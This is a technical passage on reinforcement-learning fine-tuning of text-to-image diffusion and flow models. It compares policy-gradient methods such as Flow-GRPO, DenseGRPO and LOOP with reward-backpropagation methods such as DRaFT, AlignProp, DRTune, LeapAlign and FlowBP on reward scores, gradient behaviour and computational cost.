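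Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved it by changing the sampler. They replace the flow's ordinary differential equation (ODE) with a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that has the same distribution of partly noised samples at every moment. Let t run from 1, pure noise, to 0, the finished sample, and let v be the velocity the network predicts. Pretraining uses points on the line x(t) = (1 − t) · x(0) + t · x(1), whose velocity is x(1) − x(0). The network's estimate of the starting noise is therefore

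n = x(t) + (1 − t) · v.

A deterministic step of length h gives x(t−h) = x(t) − h·v. The stochastic step is

x(t−h) = x(t) − h·v − h · (σ(t)²/2t) · n + σ(t) · √h · ε.

The third term removes some of the noise estimated by the network, and the last term adds the same amount of fresh noise on average. The network needs no retraining because the noise level can be chosen freely, as described earlier. Each step is now a Gaussian with a known mean and standard deviation σ(t)√h, and the KL penalty becomes a weighted squared distance between the tuned and pretrained velocities.

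The noise level in Flow-GRPO is σ(t) = a · √(t/(1 − t)). When Liu and colleagues trained a model to write legible text in images, learning was slow at a = 0.1 because the samples differed too little. Raising a to 0.7 made learning faster, but raising it further to 1.0 did not speed it up more. Values above 1.0 ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

Liu and colleagues also found that they could train on lower-quality images. Sampling with 10 steps during training, instead of the 40 used afterwards, made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

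Practitioners often fine-tune with a stochastic sampler but generate images with a deterministic one. The two samplers agree for the pretrained model but may not agree after tuning. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the gap between them for a diffusion model tuned with DDPO on ImageReward. A noise scale of 1 is the standard amount for a diffusion sampler.

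| Noise scale in training | ImageReward, deterministic sampler | ImageReward, stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.32 | – |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The deterministic sampler lost about 0.1 but kept most of the improvement. Slightly more noise than usual worked best, and much more noise was worse for both samplers.

### The group-relative advantage

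The other half of Flow-GRPO's name comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm first used for language models. The model generates a group of G images for the same prompt, and each image receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four images for one prompt have rewards of 5, 6, 6 and 9. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes the steps of the fourth image more probable and those of the other three less probable. The clipped objective is the same as in DDPO.

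The group mean replaces DDPO's running average, which works only if the same prompts come up repeatedly. DDPO's experiments used at most 398 prompts, whereas Flow-GRPO's text-rendering task has 20,000, many of which will come up too rarely to give a useful average.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group of images with nearly equal rewards as much influence as a group with large differences. For example, rewards of 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.4 give the same advantages as 5, 6, 6 and 9. If the small differences are errors of the reward model, the update amplifies them. If all four rewards are equal, the images provide no information about which direction is better.

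Liu and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. The model's accuracy on GenEval, which checks whether images meet the requirements in their prompts, rose from 63% to 95%. Much of the gain came from placing objects in the correct relative positions, where accuracy rose from 24% to 99%. After training on prompts that asked for two to four objects, the model also drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%.

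Their experiments also give cleaner evidence on the KL penalty than the comparison between DDPO and DPOK. GenEval accuracy reached 95% with or without the penalty. The score from DeQA, a model that rates image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it.

*DanceGRPO* (2025) appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO and applies GRPO to diffusion and flow models for images and video. According to the survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), the models DanceGRPO supports include Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and its rewards include aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and motion.

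### One reward for every noise draw

All these methods score the whole chain with a single number. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the group-relative advantage is the same at every step. In the example above, the update weights every step of the fourth image by 1.67, including any steps where the noise made the image worse.

The linear example from the previous section shows how much variance this adds. Suppose that T steps each make a separate linear contribution to the reward, with the same vector a and d noise coordinates per step. After subtracting the average reward, the estimate for step t is

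(a · ε(t)) ε(t) + Σ_{s≠t} (a · ε(s)) ε(t).

The first part is the estimate if the reward depended only on step t, and its variance is |a|²(d + 1). The second part comes from noise at the other steps. It averages to zero because the noise draws are independent, but each of its T − 1 terms adds |a|²d to the variance, for a total of |a|²(Td + 1). With 50 steps, this is about 50 times the variance of the first part alone.

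Real rewards do not split into separate contributions like this, so the factor of 50 is only an illustration. The example still suggests two kinds of remedy, a better baseline or fewer unrelated noise draws affecting each reward.

### Better baselines

A group mean includes the image's own reward, so it is not independent of that image's noise. A leave-one-out baseline averages the other images' rewards instead, which makes the gradient estimate unbiased. In the example, the fourth image's baseline falls from 6.5 to 5.67, and its margin rises from 2.5 to 3.33. For a group of K images, every margin is multiplied by K/(K − 1), so the estimate points in the same direction as the one with the group mean.

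Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, combine the leave-one-out baseline with PPO's importance sampling and clipping, and call the method leave-one-out PPO (LOOP). LOOP draws several chains per prompt instead of PPO's usual one, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Importance sampling allows each chain to be used for more than one update. In their examples, a model tuned with four chains per prompt produced a black ball and a hexagonal watermelon when prompted, while ordinary PPO failed to do so.

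Another option is to train a second network that predicts the reward and use its prediction as the baseline. Fan and colleagues did this when tuning on more than a hundred prompts at once, and it improved the final reward. Group and leave-one-out baselines save memory by avoiding the extra network. This is useful because PPO already keeps the current model, a reference model and the reward model loaded together, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

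None of these three baselines separates the contributions of the individual steps. They remove the predictable part of a reward, such as the part due to an easy prompt, but leave the effects of all the noise draws in a chain mixed together.

### Credit for individual steps

MixGRPO adds noise only at selected steps and runs the rest of the chain deterministically. Only the noisy steps have a log-probability, so the update covers only these. In the linear example, using m noisy steps instead of T reduces the per-step variance from |a|²(Td + 1) to |a|²(md + 1) and leaves fewer network calls to differentiate. But the deterministic steps receive no training signal of their own, so the choice of noisy steps has to change during training to cover the whole chain.

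Branching goes further by having several images share the same chain up to some step and then separate. The steps before the branch are identical, so they cannot cause differences in reward between the images. If only the branching step adds noise, those differences come entirely from that step.

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *DenseGRPO* that TempFlow-GRPO uses branches to obtain a reward for each step, but object that this reward still reflects the whole chain. This matters less if the group consists of branches from the same point, because subtracting the group mean removes the contribution of the steps they share.

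DenseGRPO estimates how much each step improved the image. From every partly noised sample x(t), it runs the deterministic sampler to the end and scores the resulting image. Call this score R(t). The reward for the step from x(t) to x(t−1) is then

ΔR(t) = R(t−1) − R(t).

If the image that would follow from x(t) scores 6.0 and the one from x(t−1) scores 6.4, the step receives a reward of 0.4, whatever happens later. The group-relative formula then compares these gains across images at the same step.

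The extra precision requires more computation. A 10-step chain needs 10 additional reward queries and the network calls to finish each partial sample. Deng and colleagues report that 20 training steps took 19 GPU hours with full completions and 11 when they jumped to the finished image in one step. But the shortcut performed worse than Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models are unreliable on the blurry images it produces. Full completions gave better results for the same total training time.

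The step rewards also showed that, at a = 0.7, Flow-GRPO's added noise was nearly always harmful at one of the last steps, where almost every chain had a negative gain. DenseGRPO therefore sets a separate noise level for each step, raising it while gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

The table compares the two methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using figures from Deng and colleagues. The untuned model has a DeQA score of 4.07.

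| Reward used for tuning | Untuned | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO achieved a higher reward but a lower DeQA score on all three tasks. Other measures were mixed; for example, the aesthetic score rose clearly when PickScore was the reward. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward exploitation on some tasks. Better credit assignment for individual steps helps the optimiser raise the proxy reward but does not make that reward more accurate.

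### Current use

GRPO has become a common starting point for research on tuning flow models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rapid growth in this research since mid-2025, with applications to images, video, speech, 3D objects and robot control. Researchers at Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator, worked on Flow-GRPO, and researchers at Alibaba worked on DenseGRPO. Their involvement shows commercial interest, but not that either company trained its released models with these methods. Recent work also tries to reuse more of the generated samples. *OP-GRPO* (2026), for example, trains flow models on samples from earlier versions of the model and uses importance sampling to correct for the difference between those versions and the current one.

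### Black-box rewards and low memory use

All these methods use the reward's value but not its gradient, so Black and colleagues could optimise JPEG file size, and Liu and colleagues could score rendered text by counting the character edits needed to correct it. Black and colleagues could also train their image model on Google's TPU chips while LLaVA, which they used to compute the reward, ran on a separate machine with eight GPUs. Reward backpropagation would have had to carry a gradient from one system to the other.

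The policy gradient also needs little memory, because each of its terms involves only x(t), x(t−1) and one call of the network. The program can compute the gradient for one step, add it to a running total and free the memory before the next step. Between sampling and training, a 50-step chain on Stable Diffusion's compressed array requires storing 51 arrays of 16,384 numbers, or fewer than a million numbers. Differentiating through the whole chain would require the internal activations from all 50 network calls, either kept in memory or recomputed as needed. Fan and colleagues chose a policy gradient partly to save memory and partly because they expected gradients through so many steps to be numerically unstable.

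## Backpropagating the reward through the sampler

Fan and colleagues chose a policy gradient because of two problems with reward backpropagation, memory use and unstable gradients. Both follow from the chain rule. Reward backpropagation applies the pathwise estimator to the whole sampler, holding the noise draws fixed so that the image is a differentiable function of the weights.

### The chain rule over many steps

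The calculation uses three derivatives:

- g is the derivative of the reward with respect to x(0). It is the reward gradient carried back through the decoder, and for Stable Diffusion it has 16,384 entries.
- M(t) is the derivative of x(t−1) with respect to x(t). This matrix, the Jacobian of the step, describes how a small change in the step's input changes its output.
- P(t) is the derivative of x(t−1) with respect to the weights, with x(t) held fixed.

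If the sampler took only three steps, the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights would be

g · P(1) + g · M(1) · P(2) + g · M(1) · M(2) · P(3).

The steps count down to x(0), so P(1) belongs to the last step and P(3) to the first. The last step affects the image directly. The first step affects it only through the two later ones, so its term contains both of their Jacobians. With T steps the gradient is

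Σ_t g · M(1) · M(2) ⋯ M(t−1) · P(t), for t from 1 to T.

The terms add up because every step uses the same weights.

The program computes the gradient without writing out any full Jacobian, a single one of which would have about 268 million entries for Stable Diffusion's compressed array. It starts with the vector g and works backwards. At each step, one backward pass through the network multiplies the current vector by P(t) to get that step's contribution to the weight gradient, and by M(t) to get the vector for the preceding step. The full gradient for a 50-step sampler therefore takes 50 backward passes.

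### Fitting the chain into memory

Each backward pass needs the network's activations, the intermediate results of its layers, from the matching forward pass. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that this takes about 1 TB of memory for Stable Diffusion. They multiplied the roughly 20 GB used in ordinary training on one image at a time by 50 sampling steps. The estimate is probably too high, because the program stores the weights and the optimiser's records only once, but even half that amount is far more than one GPU holds.

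AlignProp trains LoRA weights instead of the full network, which cuts the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory requirement to about 500 GB. It then uses gradient checkpointing to reduce the memory to 15 GB.

Checkpointing stores only the partly noised sample that enters each step and discards the activations. When the backward pass reaches a step, the program runs the network again on the stored sample to recreate that step's activations, then discards them after use. Peak memory is then close to that of a single network call, but every step needs a second forward pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues say this about doubles the processing needed for a training step. They also tried EDICT, a reversible sampler that avoids storing each step's input by recovering it from the output. EDICT took twice as long as checkpointing and reached a lower reward.

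### Where to stop the gradient

Although checkpointing makes the full gradient feasible to compute, most methods compute only part of it. They use stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Applying it to x(K) removes the terms for all steps before the last K. Clark and colleagues show that several methods are versions of one algorithm and differ mainly in where they apply stop-gradient.

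The earliest of these is reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the ImageReward model. ReFL stops sampling at a random late step and estimates the clean image from there in one step. The reward model scores this estimate, and the gradient passes only through the network call that produced it. In their comparison, Clark and colleagues chose the random step from the last 20 of 50. Stopping early saves sampling time, but the reward model scores an estimate that may be blurry instead of a finished image.

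Clark and colleagues' direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT) always scores the finished image. The basic version backpropagates through all the steps, using LoRA and checkpointing as AlignProp does. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. With K = 1, it needs one backward pass through the denoising network and no checkpointing, and it is identical to ReFL restricted to the last step.

DRaFT-1 uses its samples inefficiently because it runs the network 50 times to produce an image and then computes only one gradient from it. DRaFT-LV (low variance) gets more gradients from each image. It adds fresh noise to the finished image at the noise level of the last step, removes the noise in one step, scores the result and backpropagates through that step. With two noised copies per image, training was roughly twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1 and took about 10% more computation.

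Clark and colleagues also tried computing the reward gradient once, on the finished image, and reusing it for the noisy copies, but training became unstable. They suspect that the reward gradient differs too much between the finished image and its re-denoised copies. If so, a gradient from a single image is noisy even over one step.

AlignProp backpropagates through the last K sampling steps, drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that a fixed K biases training towards short-range effects, whereas a random K sometimes includes the whole chain. They adopted the random K after full backpropagation made their model produce the same image for every prompt. However, the last step is included in nearly every update, the middle one in about half, and the first in about one in 50. Their formula doesn't give extra weight to the steps it seldom includes,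 so a bias towards late steps remains.

### Why one step beat fifty

Clark and colleagues compared different values of K by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 training steps. The table gives the average HPSv2 score on separate test prompts.

| Method | Sampling steps with a gradient | HPSv2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.2695 | – |
| DRaFT | all 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |
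| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| DRaFT-LV | last 1, with noisy copies | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| ReFL | one of the last 20 | 0.3427 | 0.0732 |

Full backpropagation achieved less than half the gain of DRaFT-1, even though each of its updates took more computation. Results on the aesthetic predictor also got worse as K rose above 10.

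This is surprising at first because, averaged over enough images, the full gradient points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, while a truncated gradient leaves out real effects of the weights. But the product of Jacobians in the full gradient can explode over a long chain, as in the chaotic systems above, and it grows more in some directions than in others. For a flow model with step length h, each Jacobian is the identity matrix minus h times the derivative of the velocity. Suppose h is 0.02 and the velocity falls by 5 for each unit of x along one direction. Every step then multiplies a small change in that direction by 1.1, and the 49 Jacobians in the first step's term multiply it by about 107. If the velocity rises by 5 instead, the factor per step is 0.9 and the product is about 0.006. A few directions that grow can therefore dominate the gradient.

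Measurements fit this account. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient norm grows steeply with K. *You Only Look One Step* (2025), a paper on more efficient backpropagation through diffusion samplers, reports the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit to that limit without changing its direction, provides a more direct test. Clark and colleagues tuned on PickScore with limits from 0.001 to 1,000. The limit made almost no difference for DRaFT-1. When they backpropagated through the full chain, the tightest limit improved training substantially and the loosest impeded it, so very long gradients were part of the problem.

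Even with clipping, backpropagating through the full chain still performed worse than truncated backpropagation. For K above 30, the DRaFT-K gradient is nearly perpendicular to the DRaFT-1 gradient. Together with the growing norms, this suggests that the full chain does worse because the terms from the earlier steps far outweigh the one from the last step. Clipping can't correct this because it scales all the terms equally.

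Clark and colleagues also tried to give every step a gradient without backpropagating through a long chain of steps. They trained a second network, a critic, to predict the final reward from a partly noised sample, and differentiated through the critic instead of through the remaining steps. This did better than the full chain but worse than the truncated versions. One difficulty was that the critic predicted poorly at high-noise steps.

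AlignProp's own ablation suggests the opposite. The model's HPSv2 score rose from 0.274 before tuning to 0.291 with K = 1, 0.314 with K = 10 and 0.330 with a random K (Prabhudesai and colleagues report these scores multiplied by ten). In a survey with 500 responses per question, people also preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's 71% of the time for quality and 65% for agreement with the prompt.

For preference rewards, the evidence favours truncation. The two ablations used different models, prompts and training lengths, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the K = 1 run of Prabhudesai and colleagues gained only 0.017, against 0.077 for DRaFT-1. A likely explanation is that their settings suited K = 1 badly or that they stopped the run early. A third group, discussed in the section on layout below, trained each method for two hours on four GPUs. AlignProp came last of six on a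 newer version of HPSv2, scoring 34.0 against 39.0 for DRaFT-LV.

### How the last step changes the others

DRaFT-1 computes a gradient only for the last step, when the image is almost finished, but it changes much more than the final details because all the steps share the same weights. The step number is only one of the network's inputs, so an update computed for the last step also changes the network's output at every other step.

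Clark and colleagues checked this by switching the LoRA weights on for only part of the chain. When they used the tuned weights for just the last two or five steps, the images hardly changed. Substantial changes appeared only when they used them for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. They also tried the reverse, with the tuned weights at the beginning and the pretrained ones afterwards, and found that the early steps mattered too.

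Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar test on a model tuned with AlignProp, switching off the LoRA weights for ten steps at a time. The early steps mainly affected what the image shows, and the late steps mainly affected its fine detail.

This transfer from late steps to early ones is a by-product of the shared weights. The gradient of the last step contains no information about whether the resulting changes at high-noise steps raise the reward. The transfer probably works well for rewards that favour richer colour or more detail, because similar adjustments help at every noise level. There is less reason to expect it to work when the reward depends on where things are in the image, since the last step can hardly move them.

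### A reward that depends on layout

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with a reward for mirror symmetry. The score, where lower is better, is the average difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the pixel values so that a plain grey image does not get the best score. A second term, based on CLIP, kept the images close to their prompts. Each method tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for two hours on four A100 GPUs.

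ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRaFT-10 and AlignProp all finished with symmetry scores between 0.73 and 0.78 (lower is better), and their sample images were not symmetric. The new method, DRTune, reached 0.055. Symmetry is a property of the layout, which forms at the early, high-noise steps, and most of the failed methods had no gradient there. AlignProp had one in at least some updates, so a gradient that reaches the early steps is not enough if it is too unstable or too slow to compute.

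DRTune makes the early gradient usable by cutting the chain in a different place. A step of a diffusion sampler has the form

x(t−1) = a(t) · x(t) + b(t) · n(x(t), t; θ) + c(t) · ε,

where n is the network's noise prediction, ε is fresh noise and a, b and c are fixed numbers. The partly noised sample x(t) therefore affects the next one in two ways, directly and through the network. DRTune applies stop-gradient to the network's input, so only the direct path remains and the Jacobian M(t) shrinks to the number a(t). The product of Jacobians becomes a product of known numbers, which cannot explode through the network. The method also trains only a few equally spaced steps per image, because the gradient can now skip the steps in between.

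Stopping the gradient at the network's input also helped the older methods. The full version of DRaFT failed to learn without this change, and AlignProp needed about half as many iterations with it. Wu and colleagues also found that the gradient norm rose rapidly when the chain included 15 or more steps, and that stopping the gradient prevented this.

DRTune's advantage was much smaller on the other six rewards. It scored 40.6 on HPSv2.1, against 39.0 for DRaFT-LV and 39.4 for the better of two ReFL variants, and its PickScore was practically the same as ReFL's. Although removing books from pictures changes their content, ReFL and DRaFT-10 almost matched DRTune on this task, while AlignProp barely learned it. The need for early gradients therefore depends on the reward. All the methods used the same learning rate, a tenth of the one Clark and colleagues used in their large experiments, so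 better settings might close some of the smaller gaps, but they are unlikely to explain the thirteenfold difference in symmetry.

A longer chain can also work without these changes. *DiT-Air* (2025), a study of efficient text-to-image architectures, backpropagated through 25 steps of a 50-step chain and tuned all of the model's weights on HPSv2. It used the 2,000 prompts with the lowest scores and stopped training early because HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. The tuning reduced visible defects and improved agreement with the prompts.

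### Keeping one link between steps

DRTune gains stability by leaving a real effect out of its gradient. When tuning changes an early step, the network receives a different input at the later steps and responds differently. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of this response in the gradient for flow models.

LeapAlign first generates an image without storing any activations. It then picks two moments k and j from the chain, where k is noisier, and replaces the many steps between them with two leaps. With v as the velocity, as before, the first leap goes from x(k) to an estimate of x(j), and the second from x(j) to an estimate of the finished sample:

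x(j) ≈ x(k) − (k − j) · v(x(k)),

x(0) ≈ x(j) − j · v(x(j)).

The forward pass corrects both estimates to the values from the real chain, so the reward model scores the actual image, while the backward pass runs through the leaps. The derivative of x(0) with respect to the weights is then

−j · ∂v(x(j))/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v(x(k))/∂θ + β · j(k − j) · ∂v(x(j))/∂x(j) · ∂v(x(k))/∂θ.

The first two terms are the separate effects of the two network calls. The last term, called the nested gradient, is the effect of the earlier call through the input of the later one. It contains one Jacobian of the network, however long the original chain was. The factor β, between 0 and 1, scales this term down, and setting β to zero removes it, as DRTune does. Because k and j are random, every step of the chain eventually gets a gradient. The memory needed is still only that of two network calls. A leap that lands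 far from the real chain gives a misleading gradient, so LeapAlign also gives such leaps less weight in the loss.

### The design space

By 2026 there were enough of these methods to ask which of their ingredients matter. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, published in June, describe them all in one framework. The program generates an image without gradients and stores every partly noised sample and velocity. It then builds a separate, cheaper path for the backward pass, running the network again only at selected steps. Four choices define this path:

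1. **Reward-model input.** The reward model can score the finished image or a one-step clean estimate.
2. **Active set.** These are the steps at which the program runs the network again with gradients. Their number determines the memory required.
3. **Integration weights.** Each active velocity counts in proportion to the stretch of the chain it represents, which can be one ordinary step or a long leap.
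4. **Bridge coupling.** The gradient can pass from later active steps to earlier ones through a nested term, with a strength such as β, or the steps can be independent.

ReFL and DRaFT-LV each have one active step, and DRTune has several. None of the three has a bridge. LeapAlign has two active steps and a bridge between them. Wang and colleagues add three new combinations, all of which score the finished image.

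FlowBP-Sparse repeats the arithmetic of all 25 sampling steps with stored velocities, except at three or four steps, where it recomputes the velocity with gradients. The path therefore ends exactly at the finished image, and the gradient is a plain sum over the recomputed steps. FlowBP-Bridge splits the chain at one point and adds a nested term there. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but makes them more accurate by fitting a polynomial to the velocities at several stored points and integrating it, rather than assuming a constant velocity during each leap.

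The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two models of the FLUX family. All methods trained on HPSv2.1 for 250 or 300 iterations. Each pair gives the HPSv2.1 score, which is the proxy reward, followed by PickScore, a held-out reward. The last column gives overall GenEval accuracy on FLUX.1-dev after the same kind of training.

| Method | SD 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.2-Klein-base | GenEval |
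|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.288 / 22.50 | 0.302 / 22.59 | 0.287 / 22.32 | 63.3% |
| ReFL | 0.387 / 23.40 | 0.393 / 23.69 | 0.427 / 23.60 | 65.9% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 / 23.35 | 0.390 / 23.63 | 0.423 / 23.63 | 68.3% |
| DRTune | 0.387 / 23.29 | 0.392 / 23.67 | 0.412 / 23.57 | 66.8% |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 / 23.31 | 0.406 / 23.62 | 0.425 / 23.49 | 67.4% |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 / 23.41 | 0.408 / 23.75 | 0.438 / 23.84 | 68.2% |
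| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 / 23.41 | 0.412 / 23.80 | 0.439 / 23.77 | 68.8% |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 / 23.50 | 0.413 / 23.78 | 0.432 / 23.69 | 69.9% |

The best score in every column belongs to one of the new variants, but not always the same one. The gaps are modest. DRaFT-LV, which differentiates only the last step, achieves 79% to 90% of the best gain in HPSv2.1 on the three models. Wang and colleagues ran the older methods themselves and report a single random seed, so small differences between rows are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

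The GenEval results don't show whether short truncation could learn a layout that the reward required, and the symmetry experiment remains the more direct test. The two seem to conflict, because DRaFT-LV does better than ReFL, DRTune and LeapAlign on GenEval, which tests content and layout. On relative positions, accuracy was 17.8% before tuning, 23.3% with DRaFT-LV, 22.3% with LeapAlign and 27.3% with FlowBP-Bridge. But this category has only 400 images, so DRaFT-LV's lead over LeapAlign is four images. More importantly, the training reward was a preference score, which does little to enforce positions. Flow-GRPO, which trained a different model on GenEval itself, made far larger gains in this category.

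In their ablations, Wang and colleagues changed ReFL and DRTune to score the finished image instead of an estimate of the clean image, and left the rest of each method alone. All five of their measures improved for both methods. HPSv2.1, for instance, rose from 0.393 to 0.399 for ReFL and from 0.392 to 0.400 for DRTune, closing much of the gap to the new variants.

A moderate bridge improved FlowBP-Bridge's reward, but a strong one lowered it again. The accuracy of the leaps also affected the reward. In one LeapAlign run, the reward collapsed when the second leap ended far from the finished image. FlowBP-Lagrange's leaps were more accurate, which made such large errors less likely.

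Even the new methods concentrate on late steps. FlowBP-Sparse chooses its active steps at random, with probability proportional to the second or fourth power of a step's position in the chain, so later steps are more likely to be chosen. A single draw falls among the noisiest 12 of the 25 steps only about 3% of the time with the fourth power, which Wang and colleagues used for FLUX.1-dev, and about 12% of the time with the second power, which they used for the other two models.

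## Sample efficiency: what is counted and what has been measured

Wang and colleagues (June 2026) call reward backpropagation sample-efficient, as its developers have since 2023. Whether that is true depends on which resource is counted, because fine-tuning uses several, and a method can use less of one but more of another.

The number of reward queries matters most when the reward is slow to compute, as with a docking simulation or a large vision-language model. The number of generated images is often the same as the number of queries, but some methods query the reward several times per image. The number of network passes measures the generator's computation independently of the hardware. GPU hours determine the price of a run, but they also depend on the hardware, the batch size and the quality of the code. Human labels are expensive, but once a reward model such as PickScore has been trained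 on them, neither reward backpropagation nor policy gradients need more, however many times they query it.

### The work behind each image

A rough count shows how a comparison can depend on which of these units is used. If one forward pass of the denoising network is one unit of computation, a backward pass takes about two units, by a common rule of thumb. Sampling an image in 50 steps takes 50 units, ignoring the decoder and the reward model.

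DDPO runs the network forwards and backwards once more at each step, which adds 150 units. Full backpropagation with checkpointing also adds 150, because it repeats 50 forward passes and makes 50 backward ones. DRaFT-1 adds a single backward pass. DRaFT-LV adds the same backward pass, plus a forward and a backward pass for each of its two noisy copies. It also scores both copies as well as the finished image.

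| Method | Sampling | Gradient | Total per image | Reward queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 50 | 150 | 200 | 1 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 50 | 150 | 200 | 1 |
| DRaFT-1 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 50 | 8 | 58 | 3 |

By this count, the policy gradient uses less memory than full backpropagation but no less computation, while truncated backpropagation uses less of both. The estimate for DRaFT-LV is 12% higher than for DRaFT-1, close to the roughly 10% overhead that Clark and colleagues report.

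The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two methods, even when they belong to the same family. In the HPSv2 experiments of Clark and colleagues, DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast per training step as DRaFT-1. At 16 images per step, 10,000 steps of DRaFT-1 use 160,000 images and 160,000 reward queries. DRaFT-LV needs about 5,000 steps, which use 80,000 images but 240,000 reward queries, or three per image. DRaFT-1 therefore uses twice as many images and about 1.8 times as much network computation, while DRaFT-LV uses 1.5 times as many reward queries.

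The same can happen between the families. Suppose full backpropagation needs 1,000 images to reach some score, at 200 units of computation each. A policy-gradient method needs 5,000 images, but each takes only 16 units because the method samples in 10 steps and computes gradients at only two of them. Backpropagation then uses a fifth as many queries but 2.5 times as much computation (200,000 units against 80,000).

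Now suppose the reward model is large and one query takes 100 units. Backpropagation also needs a backward pass through the reward model, which takes another 200 units. The totals become 500,000 units for backpropagation and 580,000 for the policy gradient, so backpropagation again takes fewer units.

An alternative to tuning is to leave the model's weights unchanged and do extra computation for each new image. One such method, DOODL, backpropagates through the sampler to improve an image's starting noise. The version that Clark and colleagues tested made generation about 60 times slower. A DRaFT-1 run on 8,000 images takes about as much computation as generating 140 images with DOODL, so tuning takes less computation overall for anyone who needs many images.

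### DRaFT against DDPO

Clark and colleagues report the best-known figure, that they maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts from the DDPO experiments, each the name of a common animal. Their runs at this scale took 2,000 training steps of four images each, or about an hour and a half on four Google TPUv4 chips.

The claim that DRaFT is 200 times faster than DDPO most likely refers to reward queries rather than hours. Clark and colleagues present the comparison as one of sample efficiency and report that DDPO scored 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DRaFT's full run of 2,000 steps with four images each produced 8,000 images, about a sixth of DDPO's total, so the factor of 200 must describe how early DRaFT reached DDPO's final score. Dividing 50,000 by 200 gives 250 queries, or about 60 training steps for a version of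 DRaFT that scores each image once.

If the DDPO run used its usual 64 images per update, its 50,000 queries amounted to about 780 updates. In that case, DRaFT needed about 12 times fewer updates and 16 times fewer images per update. More than half of the advantage, on a multiplicative scale, comes from the smaller batches, as one would expect from a low-variance estimator. Because DDPO also needs more computation per image than the truncated versions of DRaFT, the ratio in network passes would be larger than 200.

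### AlignProp against DDPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with DDPO in both samples and hours, running them on the same four A100 GPUs with the same batch size. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model and the public PyTorch code for DDPO. They describe AlignProp as 25 times more data-efficient. In the HPSv2 experiment, AlignProp reached a score of 0.280 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. That is a ratio of about 29, although they call it 25-fold.

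The ratios in samples and hours are similar because the two methods do comparable work per image. AlignProp backpropagates through 25 steps on average, so by the count above it uses about 125 units per image, compared with 200 for DDPO.

The table shows average rewards after 100 epochs of training. The test prompts either name animals that were absent from training or come from parts of the HPSv2 prompt set that were not used in training.

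| Method | Aesthetic score, training prompts | Aesthetic score, test prompts | HPSv2, training prompts | HPSv2, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 5.73 | 5.64 | 0.274 | 0.286 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.21 | 6.04 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 | 0.287 | 0.293 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 | 0.330 | 0.332 |

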